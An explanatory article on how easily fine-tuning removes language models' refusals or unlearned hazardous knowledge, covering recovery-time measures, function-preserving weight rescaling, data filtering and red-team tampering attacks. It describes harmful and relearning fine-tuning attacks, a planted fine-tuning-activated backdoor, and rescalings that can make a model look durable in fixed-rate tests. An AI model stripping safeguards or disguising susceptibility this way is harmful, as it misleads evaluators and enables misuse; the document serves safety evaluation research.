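# Hidden differences in how easily a model's safety behaviour can be retrained away

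## What does it mean for safety behaviour to be easy or hard to retrain away?

Developers train large language models to behave safely, chiefly by refusing harmful requests or lacking hazardous knowledge. Further training can remove this safety behaviour, and models differ in how much further training that requires. The difference may not show in ordinary use. Two models can refuse the same requests and fail the same questions about dangerous biology, even though one needs ten times as many training steps as the other before it complies or answers. A model's *susceptibility* is how little further training it takes to remove a safety behaviour or restore removed knowledge, and *durability* is the opposite. Both matter most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

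### Training in brief

A language model computes the probability of the next piece of text from the text before it. The computation depends on a very long list of adjustable numbers, the *weights*, written together as $\theta$. Training changes the weights so as to lower a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit a set of examples. For text, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired response. The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

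$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. Each application of the rule is called a step, or update. In practice, a step uses a small random batch of examples, and the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, called the *optimiser*, is often more complex than this one.

*Fine-tuning* is the same procedure started from a model that somebody has already trained. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on medical questions, for instance. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA changes the output to

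$$y = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $B$ usually starts at zero, so the correction has no effect until training begins, and the user can merge it into $W_0$ afterwards. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than full fine-tuning. The saving is available to attackers too.

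Developers use fine-tuning to install safety behaviour. In *refusal training*, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or pairs of answers in which the refusal is marked as preferred. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, as scored by a judge that is typically another language model. Refusal training can leave the model's knowledge intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a routing problem, in which the model still represents the harmful content internally and training connects that representation to a refusal instead of an answer. *Unlearning* has the more ambitious aim of removing particular knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities.

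An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the public can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, stress that releasing one is irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model and fine-tune it on anything. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this onerous.

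### Present outputs and response to training

A set of weights $\theta$ fixes a function $f_\theta$ from prompts to outputs. Safety benchmarks, red-teaming and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) all test this function at the weights the developer released. Response to training is a separate property. It concerns the functions $f_{\theta_1}, f_{\theta_2}, \dots$ that the model passes through as someone updates $\theta$. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that evaluators often test safety only on the original model, which can make a safeguard look more resilient than it is.

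*Behaviour-matched* models score alike on a stated set of output tests before any further training. A match on one set, such as tests of refusals, may hide a mismatch elsewhere, but in some cases the match is exact. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to stop telling two categories of news story apart. They then made a copy and rescaled some of its weights in a way that leaves every output the same. With the same batches of data and the same choice of learning rates, the original needed 280 steps of retraining to recover the distinction and the rescaled copy needed 25. This was a single paired run on a very small model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about large ones. But it shows that no test of outputs, however thorough, can determine how a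 model responds to further training, because the response also depends on the geometry of the weights.

### Recovery time

Rosati and colleagues also supply a formal definition of the speed at which an attack succeeds. Let $D$ be the attack's target data, for example harmful requests with compliant answers, and let $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ be the average loss on it. An attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ specifies the weights it trains, the optimiser, the rule for step sizes and the way it samples batches. Starting from the released weights $\theta_0=\theta$, the protocol produces $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on. For a threshold $\epsilon$, the *recovery time* (they call it the hitting time) is

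$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t \in \{0,1,2,\dots\} : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

The recovery time is the first step at which the loss on the target data, averaged over the attack's random choices, is at most $\epsilon$. If that never happens, the recovery time is infinite. Experimenters often use accuracy or attack success rate instead of loss. They also have to limit the number of steps, so a run that doesn't reach the threshold within 1,000 steps counts as "more than 1,000" rather than infinite.

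To illustrate the definition, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which is also its output. An attacker wants the output to be 1 and trains the model by gradient descent on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. Each step multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\theta$ starts at 0, the loss starts at 0.5. The loss first drops below 0.005 at step 22 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at step 230 with a learning rate of 0.01, even though the starting model is the same.

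Recovery time therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and in real models every part of the attack protocol can change it. The learning rate matters, as it does in the toy case. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) tested how well models relearn hazardous biology. It found minimal change throughout fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in its main experiments, and concluded that the attack depends strongly on the learning rate. The data also matter. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the forgotten material fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. Even loosely related samples can work, since fine-tuning on biology samples also brought back forgotten knowledge about cyberattacks.

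The evidence on the optimiser and the choice of trainable weights comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and ASAM, an optimiser that favours regions where the loss changes gently, both slowed the early decline in refusals, but less so as the amount of training data grew. The choice of trainable weights also matters in theory. If two models with equal outputs differ only in weights that the attack leaves frozen, and the loss depends on the trainable weights in the same way, then Rosati and colleagues' analysis implies that the models have the same gradient on the trainable weights. An attack through a narrow adapter can therefore fail to reveal a difference that full fine-tuning would reveal.

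An attacker can choose among protocols, so a claim of durability has to concern the fastest one. For a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$, Rosati and colleagues take the smallest recovery time in the family, $\inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$. In practice, how widely to search for that minimum depends on the attacks and budgets available. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has repeatedly undone state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps, and that second-party testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

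### Other readings of susceptibility

Many experiments fix the amount of training and measure how harmful the model is at the end. Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings for each model and attack. They record the highest harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the runs in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. For unlearning, the corresponding figure is accuracy on the forgotten topic after relearning minus accuracy just after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports gains of 0.27 and 0.30 for two versions of one unlearning method, RMU. It also reports that some models recovered little because unlearning had severely damaged their general behaviour. Low recovery therefore doesn't always show that unlearning is hard to reverse, so the measurement should include a check on general ability.

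When a fixed training budget stops an attack early, a defence that only delays the attack looks the same as one that blocks it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept attacking models with built-in defences for 3,375 steps. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness. Measuring recovery time distinguishes a delayed attack from a blocked one, provided the experimenter trains for long enough to see the threshold crossed.

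Another common measure, and an older one, is the number of examples an attacker must collect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that ten harmful examples, costing under $0.20, substantially undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of steps also depends on the batch size and how many times training passes over the examples. That attack passed over its ten examples five times, while Zloczower and colleagues' 3,375 steps came from three passes over 9,000 examples in batches of eight. If harmful data are scarce, the number of examples describes the attacker's main obstacle, but steps or compute come closer for an attacker who already has the data. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as alternative measures, with no agreed standard.

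### Three cases

The most familiar case is safety training that is easily removed. *Harmful fine-tuning* removes it deliberately, by training the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. *Benign fine-tuning*, on data with no harmful content, can remove it by accident. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models with attack success rates near 0% on 100 harmless examples, and the rate rose to 85.7% in the worst result across several model families and datasets. General ability declined far less (accuracy on a science quiz fell by about 10%), and a few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals.

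The second case is *relearning*, in which removed knowledge returns easily. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the score of the model Yi-6B on the targeted material from 78.90 to zero. Adversarial prompts and jailbreaks raised it only to 0.03, so an examiner who saw only outputs would have reported success. A relearning attack, however, raised it to 78.21. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), relearning also brought back keywords that were absent from the relearning data, so those words must have come from something the unlearning had left in the weights rather than from the relearning data. More relearning steps did not always recover more, which is another reason to record results throughout an attack.

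Finally, somebody may plant a behaviour that stays absent until a user fine-tunes the model. The user's own training triggers this *fine-tuning-activated behaviour*, even if the data is harmless, whereas the author of an ordinary backdoor triggers it with a special input. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built a version of Llama-3.2-3B with such a behaviour. Before fine-tuning, it complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, against 4.4% for the normal model. After 2,000 steps on mathematics problems, it complied with 94.7%, against 24.2% for the normal model. The normal model's rise is the accidental erosion of the first case, and the planted model's rate was a further 70 points higher. Although the two models had similar refusal rates before fine-tuning, the planted one scored 56.4 on a test of school mathematics and the normal one 68.5. A buyer who could compare them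 might have noticed a difference without knowing what it was.

### Who needs the comparison

Developers face the question of how easily safety behaviour can be retrained away before they release a model's weights. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precaution. Both scores measure current outputs. What a determined downloader could do also depends on how much fine-tuning on hacking data would close the gap, which the scores don't measure.

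OpenAI had made such a measurement for its gpt-oss models a year earlier. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI holds that developers assessing an open-weight release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, accordingly trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The trained model still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They tested how dangerous the model could become after a strong attack, but not how quickly it would get there. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

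Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model have a different worry, which Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering. A company trains the model to be a better assistant in its own field, and the model loses its refusals in the process. If two candidate models refuse equally well when downloaded, the better choice is the one that will still refuse after the company's own training. The company also has to consider whether its supplier planted anything in the model.

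Auditors often have little time to compare a new version with an old one. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is enough to run many prompts, but a search on the scale of Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, with nine attacks and 40 settings for each, would take 360 attack runs per version.

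## How can two models with identical outputs learn at different speeds?

A training step follows the gradient, which depends on both the model's output and how the weights produce it. Two models can therefore compute the same function but respond differently to the same training data, even if each has only two weights.

### Two weights, one function

Let the model be $f(x) = abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights. Train it on a single example with input $x = 1$ and target $y = 0$, using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - y)^2$. The output on this example is $ab$, and each step of gradient descent makes the changes

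$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(ab)\,b, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta\,(ab)\,a.$$

The settings $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both compute $f(x) = x$ for every input, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish them. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first setting needs 449 steps to bring the output within 0.1 of the target, while the second needs one step.

This happens because the output's sensitivity to $b$ equals $a$. When $a$ is 10, the gradient for $b$ is ten times as large as when $a$ is 1, and a single step takes $b$ from 0.1 to $0.1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0$. From $(1, 1)$, the same step takes each weight only from 1 to 0.99, and later steps are even smaller because the gradient shrinks with the output.

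The advantage disappears when the learning rate rises:

| Learning rate | Steps from (1, 1) | Steps from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 449 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 149 | 21, after large swings |
| 0.05 | 89 | never (diverges) |
| 1 | 1 | never (diverges) |

Multiplying the two updates together gives an exact rule for the output $f_t = a_t b_t$:

$$f_{t+1} = \left(1 - \eta\lambda_t + \eta^2 f_t^2\right) f_t, \qquad \lambda_t = a_t^2 + b_t^2.$$

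*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) analysed this model and wider versions of it. $\lambda$ is the sum of the squared sensitivities of the output to each weight. It starts at 2 for $(1, 1)$ and at 100.01 for $(10, 0.1)$, and it is a local measure of *curvature*, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move.

Curvature limits the learning rate $\eta$. For a single weight $w$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, the curvature is $h$ and the gradient is $hw$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/h$, the magnitude of this factor exceeds 1, and every step moves $w$ further from the minimum.

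In the two-weight model the curvature can change during training, so training can still succeed at rates somewhat above that limit. Lewkowycz and colleagues found three regimes. Below a rate of $2/\lambda$, the output shrinks from the start. Between $2/\lambda$ and about $4/\lambda$, the output swings more and more widely while $\lambda$ falls, and training settles once $\lambda$ is low enough for that rate. Above about $4/\lambda$, $\lambda$ grows and training diverges. For $(10, 0.1)$ the two limits are about 0.02 and 0.04. At a rate of 0.03, the output changes sign at each of the first seven steps and reaches about 28 at step 6, when the curvature has already begun to drop steeply. After step 7 the output stays negative and shrinks steadily towards zero, and the curvature ends near 7.5. These limits come from an analysis of wide networks, so they are approximate for a model this small.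 The same three regimes appeared in practical networks, with an upper limit nearer $12/\lambda$ for a common type.

So a change of scale can speed up training at a small learning rate, but it also lowers the largest rate that works. As the last row of the table shows, the "slow" setting reaches the target in one step at a learning rate of 1. One setting therefore trains much faster than the other at any fixed small rate, but they train equally fast if an attacker picks the best rate for each.

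That escape is less complete in a real network, because one learning rate has to serve many directions at once. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in all of them. The steepest direction caps the rate, and progress along the flat directions is then slow. Suppose $L$ bounds the curvature of a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and the attacker wants a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For the best possible method that uses only gradients, the guarantee holds after

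$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. With $D$ fixed, a hundredfold increase in curvature makes that number about ten times as large. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, turn this into a defence, though one that a skilled attacker can undo.

Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show both effects of scale. They enlarged the strongest components of a few weight matrices and inserted layers that cancel the change, so the outputs stayed the same. With the Muon optimiser at one learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average time to a successful attack from 316 steps to 140, although the runs varied widely. With multipliers of 10,000 and 100,000, training wrecked the model in every run.

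### Rescaling as a hidden change of learning rates

The two-weight example is a case of *function-preserving rescaling*, a change to the weights that leaves every output the same but alters how the model responds to training. The general effect takes three lines of algebra. Let an invertible matrix $A$ turn the weights $\theta$ into $\theta' = A\theta$, and suppose the loss is the same at both, $\mathcal{L}(A\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, whatever $\theta$ is. Differentiating both sides gives

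$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(A\theta) = A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Now run gradient descent on the rescaled weights, $\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta'_t)$, and translate each step back into the original weights by multiplying by $A^{-1}$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t), \qquad P = A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

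Training the rescaled model is thus the same as training the original with its gradient multiplied by $P$, known in optimisation as a *preconditioner*. If $A$ only rescales individual weights, $P$ gives each weight its own learning rate. The setting $(10, 0.1)$ comes from $(1, 1)$ by multiplying $a$ by 10 and $b$ by 0.1, so $P$ multiplies the rate for $a$ by 0.01 and the rate for $b$ by 100. A nominal rate of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Starting from $(1, 1)$, these rates take $b$ to zero in one step, just as the nominal rate does starting from $(10, 0.1)$.

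If a rescaling multiplies every relevant rate by the same number, the attacker can cancel it by changing the learning rate $\eta$. Rosati and colleagues, in their paper on removing information, show this with a small trainable layer on top of a frozen language model, Pythia-160M. They multiplied the layer's inputs by a scale $s$ and released it with all its trainable weights at zero, so the outputs were identical at every scale. They then trained it to sort news stories into four categories. At $s = 1$, the median run reached 70% accuracy after one step. At $s = 0.05$ it took 51 steps, at $s = 0.02$ it took 306, and at $s = 0.015$ no run reached 70% within 500 steps. The scale multiplies the effective learning rate by $s^2$, so dividing the nominal rate by $s^2$ exactly reproduces the run at $s = 1$.

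A rescaling that speeds up some weights and slows down others is harder to cancel, since no single value of $\eta$ matches it. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, allow one of this kind. In a transformer's attention layers, each position in the text produces a *query* and a *key*. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that compute queries and keys from the internal activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ at two positions, then for any positive number $\alpha$

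$$(\alpha W_Q x_i)\cdot(\alpha^{-1}W_K x_j) = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j).$$

Multiplying the query matrix by $\alpha$ and dividing the key matrix by $\alpha$ leaves the model's outputs unchanged, apart from rounding. Under plain gradient descent, however, this divides the effective learning rate of the query weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies that of the key weights by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 8$, the key weights learn 64 times faster and the query weights 64 times slower, while all other weights learn at their usual rates.

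The formula for $P$ holds only for plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser most people use for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. This largely cancels out the gradient's size, so the rescaling should still matter, but less, with factors nearer 8 than 64 for $\alpha = 8$.

Rosati and colleagues applied six values of $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 8 to Pythia-14M, a tiny model, and taught each copy the same 128 random pairings, using the same batches in the same order. With one run per value, the copies took between 865 and 1,825 steps to reach the same loss. In their BERT-Tiny experiment, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. The attacker could choose the best of three learning rates for each copy, and both copies did best at the highest, so a still higher rate might have helped the slower copy and narrowed the gap.

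### The Deep Ignorance comparison

In the largest test of the idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if it had never read about it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then attacked the models by training them on papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

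The natural explanation is that an attacker has to teach the filtered model material that the other models merely hide. Rosati and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the filtered and unfiltered models happen to differ in how their weights are scaled. They trained all the weights of the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They held out 100 of its 1,273 questions for testing. The attack made one pass over the rest in batches of four, for a total of 293 steps of gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. They attacked each model both with its weights as released and after a query-key rescaling, using three random orderings of the data in each condition.

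| Model | $\alpha$ | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

As released, the unfiltered model learned faster than the filtered one and ended higher. Rescaling the filtered model by 8 brought it level with the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model by 1/24 made it the slowest of the four, although it had been trained on everything the filter removed. Rosati and colleagues argue that the reported resistance is an artefact of how the weights are expressed, and that filtering may add little or no resistance once the comparison accounts for this.

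The experiment shows that a ranking by recovery time can depend on a property that doesn't affect outputs and can be changed in one pass over a few matrices. A developer could exploit this, because the slowed unfiltered model would look durable in a test at a fixed learning rate even though nobody had removed anything from it.

The stronger conclusion about filtering goes further than the data support. On the held-out questions, which better show whether knowledge carries over to new cases, rescaling the filtered model closed only about 9 points of a 15-point gap. The recovery times are also coarse. The experimenters measured accuracy every 25 steps, so the original difference between 125 and 150 steps is a single interval, and this attack hardly reproduced the advantage it was meant to explain. The apparent reversal on held-out questions, 42.7% against 45.3%, is a difference of fewer than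 three questions in a hundred.

The experiment also didn't include the unfiltered model at $\alpha = 8$. If the same rescaling speeds up both models, the filtered one might still learn more slowly when each is at its fastest, and durability depends on the fastest attack. Slowing the unfiltered model doesn't help answer this question, because no attacker would choose to do that.

A model trained directly on the test questions could also learn a shortcut without learning any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and they built stricter versions of the test to exclude such shortcuts. The two slower conditions ended at 43% and 45%, about what the shortcut alone would score. The other two scored higher, so they must have learned or recovered something more, but the experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of improvement. Learning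 to answer questions in 293 steps is also a different task from learning a field from 305 million tokens of papers.

The filtered model's resistance depends heavily on the attack, as results with another optimiser confirm. In the earlier paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues attacked the same model with AdamW, a variant of Adam. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it reached only 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after 126 steps on average. A Llama model with the same knowledge suppressed by the unlearning method RMU took 23 steps at the higher rate, but it started from a different base model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of filtering itself.

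O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, still describe filtering as the more durable approach and use it as the baseline for their own method. In their attacks on models of up to a billion weights, they chose for each model the learning rate and schedule that succeeded with the least data. This removes the effect of a uniform change of scale, but not necessarily that of a rescaling that treats queries and keys differently. A decisive test of the Deep Ignorance result would search over both the learning rate and $\alpha$ for both models and use the original attack on biology papers.

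### What removing information can guarantee

Besides comparing the two models, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* makes a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on the experiments. It concerns *certificates*, the paper's term for guarantees that recovery will take at least some number of steps. These guarantees are computed from a score measured on the released model.

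Let $s(\theta)$ be the score and $B(s)$ the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the score stays the same under function-preserving rescaling, as any score based purely on outputs must. Then every rescaled copy of a model gets the same guarantee, and the guarantee has to be true for all of them, including the one that recovers fastest. Writing $T_g\theta$ for the copies and $\tau^\epsilon$ for recovery time under an attack $\mathcal{A}$,

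$$B(s(\theta)) \le \inf_g \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g\theta;\mathcal{A}).$$

Even with this ceiling, the guarantee can be useful if recovery is slow in every copy. But a slow recovery observed in the released copy supports no guarantee by itself. An attacker who can apply any of these rescalings before training can turn each copy into any other, so all the copies have the same fastest recovery time for that attacker. A rescaling can therefore help a defender only against a restricted attack.

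One possible score is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, the score would measure how much information the weights carry about the harmful data. For unlearning, it would measure how much information the model's internal representation of an input carries about the correct answer. The score is appealing because recovery might be slow when this information is zero, since the attacker would be starting from nothing.

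Rosati and colleagues use a model with one weight to show that a model can learn quickly even if its outputs reveal nothing about the correct answer. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct answer is $Y = X$. The model outputs $aX$, and its developer releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always 0. On any sample of the data, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$, whose gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One step with a learning rate of 1 sets $a$ to 1, which makes every output correct. The same can happen when harmful data is filtered out of training. If the developer adds a second weight for a useful task and trains only that weight on safe data, the released weights are independent of the harmful data, but recovery still takes one step. A guarantee that covers this attack and is based only on information therefore cannot ensure that recovery takes more than one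 step when that information is zero.

A model with two weights shows how widely recovery times can vary. Let the output be $abX$ with the same data. The settings $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ both output zero for every input, so both remove the information perfectly. From $(0, 1)$, one step with a learning rate of 1 reaches $(1, 1)$ and zero loss. From $(0, 0)$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights and the recovery time is infinite. An unlearning procedure that measures only information, or only outputs, does not favour either setting. Even $(0, 0)$ is not safe in practice, because an attacker can edit a weight by hand and then start training.

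One can object that the one-step example is unusually easy, because its input already contains the answer and the model only has to switch on a connection. Much hazardous knowledge can't be inferred from the input in this way. For example, if a model has never been trained on which mutation made a virus spread more easily, it can't work that out from the wording of a question, and the attacker must supply the fact or something from which it follows. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their example already support the task, and they present the result as a limit on guarantees rather than a case against filtering or unlearning. A guarantee would need further assumptions about how fast the attack can make progress, which the paper doesn't supply. Its convergence theorem gives an upper limit on the attacker's time under certain conditions, but a defender needs a lower limit.

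The order of training can also change recovery time without changing how much information the model retains about a harmful example. Take a model whose single weight is its output, start it at zero, and train it on one harmful example with target $+1$ or $-1$ and many safe examples with target 0. Each later safe step shrinks the trace of the harmful example without erasing it, so the sign of the weight still reveals the target wherever the example falls in the sequence. But a later harmful example leaves the model closer to the attacker's goal when retraining begins. The effect in this toy model is small. With 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, an attacker who wants a loss of 0.005 needs 22 steps if the harmful example came first and 21 if it came last. In experiments with Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues moved a fixed block of training on a target task to different points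 in a stream of ordinary text. Recovery again tended to be faster when the block came later, and for classifying news, recovery time dropped sharply when the block was near the end of the stream. Unlike the rescaled copies, these models could also differ in their outputs.

### Present behaviour and future learning

Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, gives a general definition that covers these cases. Choose a set of output tests and let $B(\theta)$ be the results that weights $\theta$ obtain on them. The *present-behaviour fiber* for a particular set of results $b$ is everything that obtains those results:

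$$F_b = \{\theta : B(\theta) = b\}.$$

Two models in the same fiber have a hidden difference if at least one future course of training from a stated list would make them respond differently. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are in the same fiber but respond differently after a single training step at a learning rate of 0.01, so a model's present behaviour doesn't determine how it will learn. Adding output tests can make a fiber smaller by separating models that gave the same outputs on the first tests. However, no output test can separate a model from its rescaled copies, because they all give the same output on every input.

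Wang credits the basic fact to earlier studies of rescaled networks. Wang's definition goes further by covering the whole state of a training run, including the optimiser's memory. The Adam optimiser, for example, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and computes the next step from their ratio. Two runs can have identical weights and different averages but the same ratio. They behave alike and would take the same next step if no new gradient arrived, but new gradients enter each run's two averages at different rates, so the runs' weights diverge.

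Wang constructed such pairs for adapters trained on the language model Mistral-7B, and found a difference in all twelve tests with new gradients and none in the controls with zero gradients. The differences were tiny, between about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, so they support the principle but do not suggest a practical danger. Optimiser memory also matters less for open-weight models, because someone who downloads only the weights has to start with a fresh optimiser, so any hidden differences must lie in the weights.

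The definition requires exact equality on the chosen tests, but in practice behaviour-matched models agree only within some tolerance. Wang notes that two models that each approximately match a third may not match each other. If model A scores within two points of B, and B within two points of C, then A and C may be four points apart. Two models that match within tolerance may also stop matching after the same training step is applied to both. An experimenter who compares recovery times across several matched models therefore has to check each pair directly, and small initial differences in behaviour may account for some of the difference in recovery.

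## How is susceptibility measured by attacking the model?

The most direct way to compare two models' recovery times is to attack a copy of each. In *red-team fine-tuning*, testers train each copy against its safeguards, then record how harmful it has become and whether it is still capable. Other measures of susceptibility try to predict the outcome of such an attack, so this is the standard for judging them. Its weakness is that the testers' choice of attack can determine the result.

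### Why prompting is not enough

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompting with tampering on a large scale. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, and saved eight versions from each. With one more model that was already public, they had 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six *tampering attacks*, which change the weights or the internal activations. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%. These are the results for four of the methods, each at its best balance of forgetting and general ability:

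| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of full fine-tuning and LoRA did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning was also quick, taking at most 50 steps per run, while gradient-based prompt searches needed between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes through the model. This comparison is rough because the passes differ in size.

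The shortest attack, a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. As in the earlier relearning experiments, most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

### What testers have to choose

The choice of training data depends on whose behaviour the test imitates. Testers use harmful examples to imitate an attacker and harmless ones to imitate a company adapting the model to its own work. They use a mixture to imitate an attacker who has to hide a few harmful examples from a provider that screens the data, which matters for closed models with a fine-tuning service. Nobody screens the data when someone fine-tunes downloaded open weights, so Hossain and colleagues raised the share of harmful data to 100% when they adapted three earlier attacks that had hidden 2% among harmless examples.

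Testers also have to decide which weights to train, at what learning rate, for how long and how many times. Short training runs make defences look stronger. All 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' extended runs against defended models left the model more harmful than it was at release.

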